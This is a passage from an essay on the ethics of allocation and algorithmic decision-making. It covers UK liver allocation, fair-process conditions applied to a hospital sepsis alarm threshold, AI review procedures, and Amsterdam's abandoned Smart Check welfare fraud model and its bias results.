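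The UK scheme combines urgency, waiting time, benefit and chance. According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. The score applies further down the queue. There, a random draw allocates about 10% of livers to patients with less common conditions, whom the score doesn't cover and who make up a similar share of new patients.

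### The case for a single scale

A consequentialist, who judges choices only by their results, can reply that philosophers have made this harder than it is. On this view, longer lives, less pain and less fear all add to people's welfare, and the best scheme is the one that produces the most welfare. There is an answer even if nobody knows for certain what it is, and operators are free to choose only when the best schemes tie exactly.

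There is a good case for comparing lives with waiting time. The health service has to rank patients, and any ranking implies a view about how much each benefit is worth. Suppose one rule gives up ten years of life to spare patients a year of waiting, and another gives up only two. The service could accept more waiting under the first rule and less under the second, and save more life with no extra waiting overall. People who refuse to make the comparison are likely to miss such chances, and patients will die as a result.

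Still, a ranking shows what someone chose, not whether they chose well. A single scale must also include some view about distribution. Let w be how much a year of life counts for Carol, who is close to death, compared with a year for Anna. Carol should get the liver if:

w × 12 > 30

That requires w to be above 2.5. A utilitarian, who counts every year equally, sets w at 1 and chooses Anna. A *prioritarian* thinks benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, and might set w at 2, which still favours Anna, or at 3, which favours Carol. She also has to decide who is worse off. Carol has less time left, but Anna will have had a much shorter life if she dies, so the extra weight might belong to her. Better survival data would make the 12 and the 30 more precise but would not determine w. The utilitarian can say that 1 is the natural choice because it favours nobody, but people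 who put the sickest first disagree that nobody should be favoured.

Measuring quality of life also means assuming that a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health. Saving a disabled person may then count for less than saving someone else, as Narayanan and colleagues point out. Leaving quality of life out avoids this problem but ignores the misery of waiting, which many younger patients complain about.

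Rights are the hardest test for consequentialism. Families in the UK now refuse consent to donation in about 41% of cases. If hospitals took those livers anyway, more patients would live. A consequentialist can answer that people would lose trust in doctors and donation would collapse, and may well be right. But then the families' refusal matters only because of what would happen if the public found out. Most people think that taking the organs would wrong the families, or the person who died, even if nobody ever learned of it. A consequentialist can count the violation itself as a bad result, but then has to say how many lives it is worth, and the original disagreements return as disagreements about that number.

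The consequentialist may be right that every choice has an answer, but an operator can't use that to end an argument with people who reject the weights. The view's requirement of consistency is more useful, and it doesn't depend on whether a true scale exists.

### What remains after a justified choice

Suppose the health service gives the liver to Carol for good reasons, and Anna dies waiting. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two moral claims conflict, acting on the stronger one doesn't cancel the other. Philosophers call what is left over a *moral remainder*. Someone who chose rightly may still reasonably regret what they did. This differs from regretting an error because they would make the same choice again.

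In Anna's case, this regret seems to correspond to something owed, though a consequentialist may think it is useful only because it keeps doctors careful. Her parents would have no complaint if the service had found her claim to be false, as it might with a patient who turned out not to need a transplant. But her claim was as good after the decision as before it. The service owes her parents an honest explanation, and it owes future patients an effort to make such choices rarer. As part of that effort, the health service is piloting centres that use machines to assess and repair livers that surgeons would once have rejected.

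Regret can also take the place of action. A manager who feels terrible about younger patients but keeps a formula that understates how much they benefit has not addressed their complaint.

### Some answers are still wrong

Some schemes are still worse than others. No reasonable rule would offer the liver to Dan before Carol, because she needs it more urgently, would gain more years and has waited longer. People who disagree completely about how to rank Anna, Ben and Carol can agree on that.

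Whole schemes can fail in the same way. Since 2018, hospitals have turned down 2,006 livers at every normal stage of the process. The health service then quickly offered them to any centre that would take them, and surgeons transplanted 777. Without that last step, the scheme would have left the patients who received them worse off and helped nobody. Delay can be just as hard to defend, because a dispute about values can't excuse failing to make changes that everyone has already accepted. PSC Support complains that the service had not made some changes to the scheme more than five years after agreeing to them.

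Other options are wrong because of what they do to people, whatever they achieve overall. A scheme that ranked patients by race would violate their right to equal treatment even if it saved more years of life. Scanning a crowd for wanted people is harder to judge, but a police force that added peaceful protesters to its watchlist because it disliked their opinions couldn't defend this as one of several reasonable choices.

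An operator can also go wrong through a series of choices that each look acceptable. Suppose the health service starts with the urgency scheme and fast transport, then switches to the lifetime scheme, which is permissible if neither is better. A few years later it switches back to the urgency scheme, but by then it has dropped fast transport. This switch is also permissible if neither option is better. The result is worse than the starting point, because patients have the same scheme but their livers arrive later.

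## How operators can decide when people disagree

People who disagree about how many false sepsis alerts to accept may still agree on a fair way to decide. Similarly, voters can accept an election their candidate lost if they believe the count was honest and they will get another chance. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, applied this idea to health services that can't afford everything, and argued that establishing a fair process is easier than agreeing on principles.

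How much a fair process can justify depends on the kind of choice. John Rawls contrasted gambling with criminal trials. If two friends toss a coin for a spare ticket, the result is fair whoever wins, because nothing besides the toss determines who should get it. But a defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so a fair trial can still convict an innocent person. Choosing an alarm threshold resembles both cases. A fair process can settle how many false alarms a hospital will accept to avoid one missed case when several answers are reasonable, but the alarm can still be useless even if the threshold was chosen fairly.

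### Four conditions, tested on a sepsis alarm

Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set four conditions for a fair decision and called them *accountability for reasonableness*. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong adapts these conditions to algorithms in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*.

1. **Publicity.** The organisation publishes its decision and the reasons for it.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms everyone could accept, would agree are relevant.
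3. **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the decision, and the organisation can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the first three conditions are met.

Suppose a hospital has the same results as Tufts Medicine and is considering a threshold of 25. To meet the publicity condition, it would announce that the alarm catches 62% of cases, with about six false alerts for each one caught, and explain why it finds that acceptable. Wong adds that organisations should say in plain language which groups gain and which lose. Here that means telling patients under 34 that the alarm misses about two-thirds of sepsis cases in their age group.

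The relevance condition rules out some reasons. A patient can accept that nurses have time to check only so many alerts, even if she would like them to check more, but "the supplier suggested 25" gives her no reason to accept that number. The condition doesn't settle every disagreement, however. Suppose the nurses would accept four false alerts per case and the patients' representatives would accept 15. Both sides have relevant reasons, but at six false alerts per case the nurses would switch the alarm off and the representatives would keep it.

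Wong also reports that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". He is sympathetic to an amendment by Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers look for the option most acceptable to the people who like it least. A patient who may die of undetected sepsis has a graver complaint than a nurse whose work is interrupted, so the amendment favours keeping the alarm. It may even favour a lower threshold, provided nurses don't get so many alerts that they stop responding.

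Unlike a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a drug, a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed can't appeal in time, because she doesn't know that the alarm stayed silent. Appeals therefore have to be against the alarm's threshold. Staff, patients and families could have a right to request a review of the threshold, and the hospital could schedule one after three months even if nobody asks. The hospital also needs someone other than the team that bought the system to handle enforcement.

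Another hospital could meet all four conditions and choose a different threshold. That seems acceptable if both hospitals can explain their choices, though an explanation won't comfort a patient who would have had an earlier alert at the other hospital.

### Three procedures for reviewing AI

Stanford Health Care reviews whether AI tools are fair, useful and reliable, using a process described in *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024). Reviewers look for conflicts over values, simulate how useful the tool would be, project its costs and check that the hospital's computers can run it. They then plan how to deploy and monitor it. The simulation is valuable because a model that flags 50 patients a day helps much less if staff can see only 20. Two of the first six tools reviewed went on to planning and implementation, so the review doesn't approve everything. But the review requires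 data scientists and ethicists, whom many hospitals don't have, and Stanford is judging its own projects.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, mainly from public bodies and private companies that provide public services, before they first use most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. They must then notify a national authority of the results but don't need its approval, so an operator could accurately describe a serious harm and still go ahead. Only the Act's recitals, which aren't binding, mention consulting affected groups. The assessment, like the duty to inform people, probably wouldn't apply to a sepsis alarm.

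The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. They advised hospitals to set up AI governance, protect privacy and data, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially, check for risk and bias, and train staff. The guidance was voluntary when it came out, and it leaves each hospital to decide how bad a result has to be before anyone acts on it.

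### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam took most of these precautions with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. Before Smart Check, caseworkers sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, hoping to send fewer people to investigators, find more of the real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

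The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check's designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, lists assessments of how the system affects data protection and human rights. If the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated and a third made the decision.

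The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives, still wanted the city to stop. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that using personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. The city dropped age and some other variables but carried on.

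In 2022 the city tested the first model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

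The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch ones in the last. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that the same share of each group would be investigated needlessly. This is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't equalise the risk for applicants with nothing to investigate. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in the test and 60% of the non-Dutch ones did need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

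To reduce the bias, the city gave more weight in training to past cases where a Western applicant had needed investigation or a non-Western applicant hadn't, and less weight to the rest. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to parents.

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. The table shows which group each method was more likely to wrongly flag.

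| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model, in tests | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Men | Men | Women (by 22%) |
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Little difference | Dutch |

The journalists and the city disagree about how well the model performed overall. The journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. The city reported that the model appeared to do better, with fewer false positives. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two. Randomly assigning half of the applications to caseworkers would have helped resolve the disagreement.

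Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have fixed the threshold, but not the reversal of the bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The pilot was probably too small to provide that certainty. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would mean about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large almost one time in five.

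The caseworkers never had to pass such a test. The city went back to them even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has since repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, described stopping as "a decision to go back to the analog process". Stopping was still defensible because the pilot hadn't clearly shown that the model was useful, but the model's bias alone would have been a weak reason to prefer caseworkers who were also biased.

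The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The public register marks Smart Check as out of use, but in September 2025 it still listed the benefits the city had expected before the pilot rather than its results.

### Whether consultation changes decisions

The Participation Council changed which facts Smart Check used, but not whether the city tried it. openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial", which seems generous, because the city rejected the council's main advice and stopped only after the pilot. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) then abolished the council, citing an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly. It doesn't mention Smart Check. A new council reserves at least six of its twelve seats for welfare clients or their representatives, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit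 verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), but it can also only advise.

In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 members of the public as the Citizens' Biometrics Council to discuss face recognition and similar technologies. The council called for stronger laws and an independent oversight body, and the British government proposed both in 2026. The council's discussions may have contributed, but so may court cases, campaigns and police mistakes. The patient group that warned in 2015 about the liver score's five-year horizon also waited about ten years for a review to recommend a different score. These few cases suggest that consultation changes a project's details more easily than it stops the project.

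Consultation can also reveal preferences that an operator would otherwise guess wrongly. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decision-makers in three of the four settings. They also had to choose between biased and inaccurate systems, such as a hiring system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise accurate and one that favoured nobody but was often wrong. Their choices depended heavily on the setting, so a hospital can't rely on a survey about mortgages to learn how people weigh accuracy against bias in healthcare. The researchers had removed the "no preference" option after a trial run, so some of these preferences may be weak.

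### What to settle before launch

Ko (2026) argues that hospitals should turn general principles for AI into controls that someone can audit, covering things such as the threshold, the number of alerts and drift, which is a gradual change in how well a model works. For a sepsis alarm, a hospital might write down the following before launch. (The entries are invented.)

| To settle | Example |
|---|---|
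| Exchange rate between errors | Up to nine false alerts per case caught |
| Who approved it | A named committee that includes ward nurses and patients, with any dissent recorded |
| What staff measure | Cases caught before a doctor suspected sepsis, cases missed, false alerts and response times, by age, sex and ethnicity |
| What triggers a pause | More than nine false alerts per case over four weeks, or fewer than half of cases caught |
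| Who can order a pause | The senior nurse on duty |

The first trigger follows from the exchange rate, because above nine the alarm does more harm than good by the hospital's own standard. The second trigger is needed because an alarm that stopped sounding would never set off the first. Writing both down in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result later, when people have invested money and pride in the system.

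A pause rule can stop a system that hasn't changed. With about 1,600 alerts every four weeks, as at Tufts, the ratio would almost never rise from six to above nine by chance. At a hospital with a tenth as many alerts, this would cause a needless pause about once every 18 months. Measuring over 12 weeks would nearly eliminate these pauses, but a faulty alarm could then run three times as long before the rule paused it.

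Rules about bias need even more data. Tufts had so few sepsis cases among patients under 34 that the alarm's true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%. A hospital that promised to pause at any difference between groups would pause constantly. Hospitals should instead decide how large a gap matters and how long it will take to detect one. If someone else finds a serious bias first, as researchers did in Essex, the hospital can still stop early.

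### How often hospitals check

In a US government analysis of a 2024 survey, about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring it after launch. The hospitals were describing their own conduct, and a single check could count. Using the previous year's survey, Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

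Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test their models, so patients at poorer hospitals may be getting less-tested tools. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports that participants in the Houston focus groups shared this concern, because most testing happens in well-funded centres like theirs. Hospitals with the same supplier could pool the cost of testing, though each would still need to check its own results.

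### Objections to relying on procedure

Operators can consult people for appearance only, with no intention of changing their plans. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. An operator can guard against this by stating beforehand which answers would change its plans. If none would, it should call the event an information meeting.

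Affected people may also lack the power to use what they are told. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that publishing how an algorithm works can leave people dependent on experts. Lighthouse Reports had Smart Check's code and the city's cooperation, but its analysis still took eight months, and few welfare applicants could do the same. Even projects meant to include everyone may give patients only a small role. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026), a European framework for hospital AI, drew on workshops with clinicians, officials, developers and unions. It treated these experts as potential patients too, and added comments from two patient organisations.

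According to the same article, German employees' representatives have a legal right to share in decisions about systems that monitor staff. Patients and welfare recipients could have a similar right, but giving everyone affected a full veto would go too far in some cases, since people on a police watchlist could then block the cameras. A right to demand an independent review, with money to pay for an expert, seems a better compromise.

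Procedures also take time, and patients go without a useful sepsis alarm while a committee discusses it. A hospital can avoid much of this delay. It has to run the alarm silently for some months anyway to choose a threshold, and it can consult staff and patients during that time. It can also review a tool that schedules appointments less thoroughly than one that affects treatment.

The most serious objection is that a fair process can approve something wrong. *The ethical canary*, a 2024 paper on setting priorities in healthcare, points out that people disagree about what makes a procedure fair, and that someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check, agreed that the city had used every recommended safeguard. He still thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea" because it judged people on data about past behaviour, and more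 consultation would not have resolved that objection.

An operator has to rule out some options before asking anyone's opinion, because approval doesn't remove every objection. For example, peaceful protesters on a police watchlist would have just as strong a complaint if a panel of residents had approved the list.
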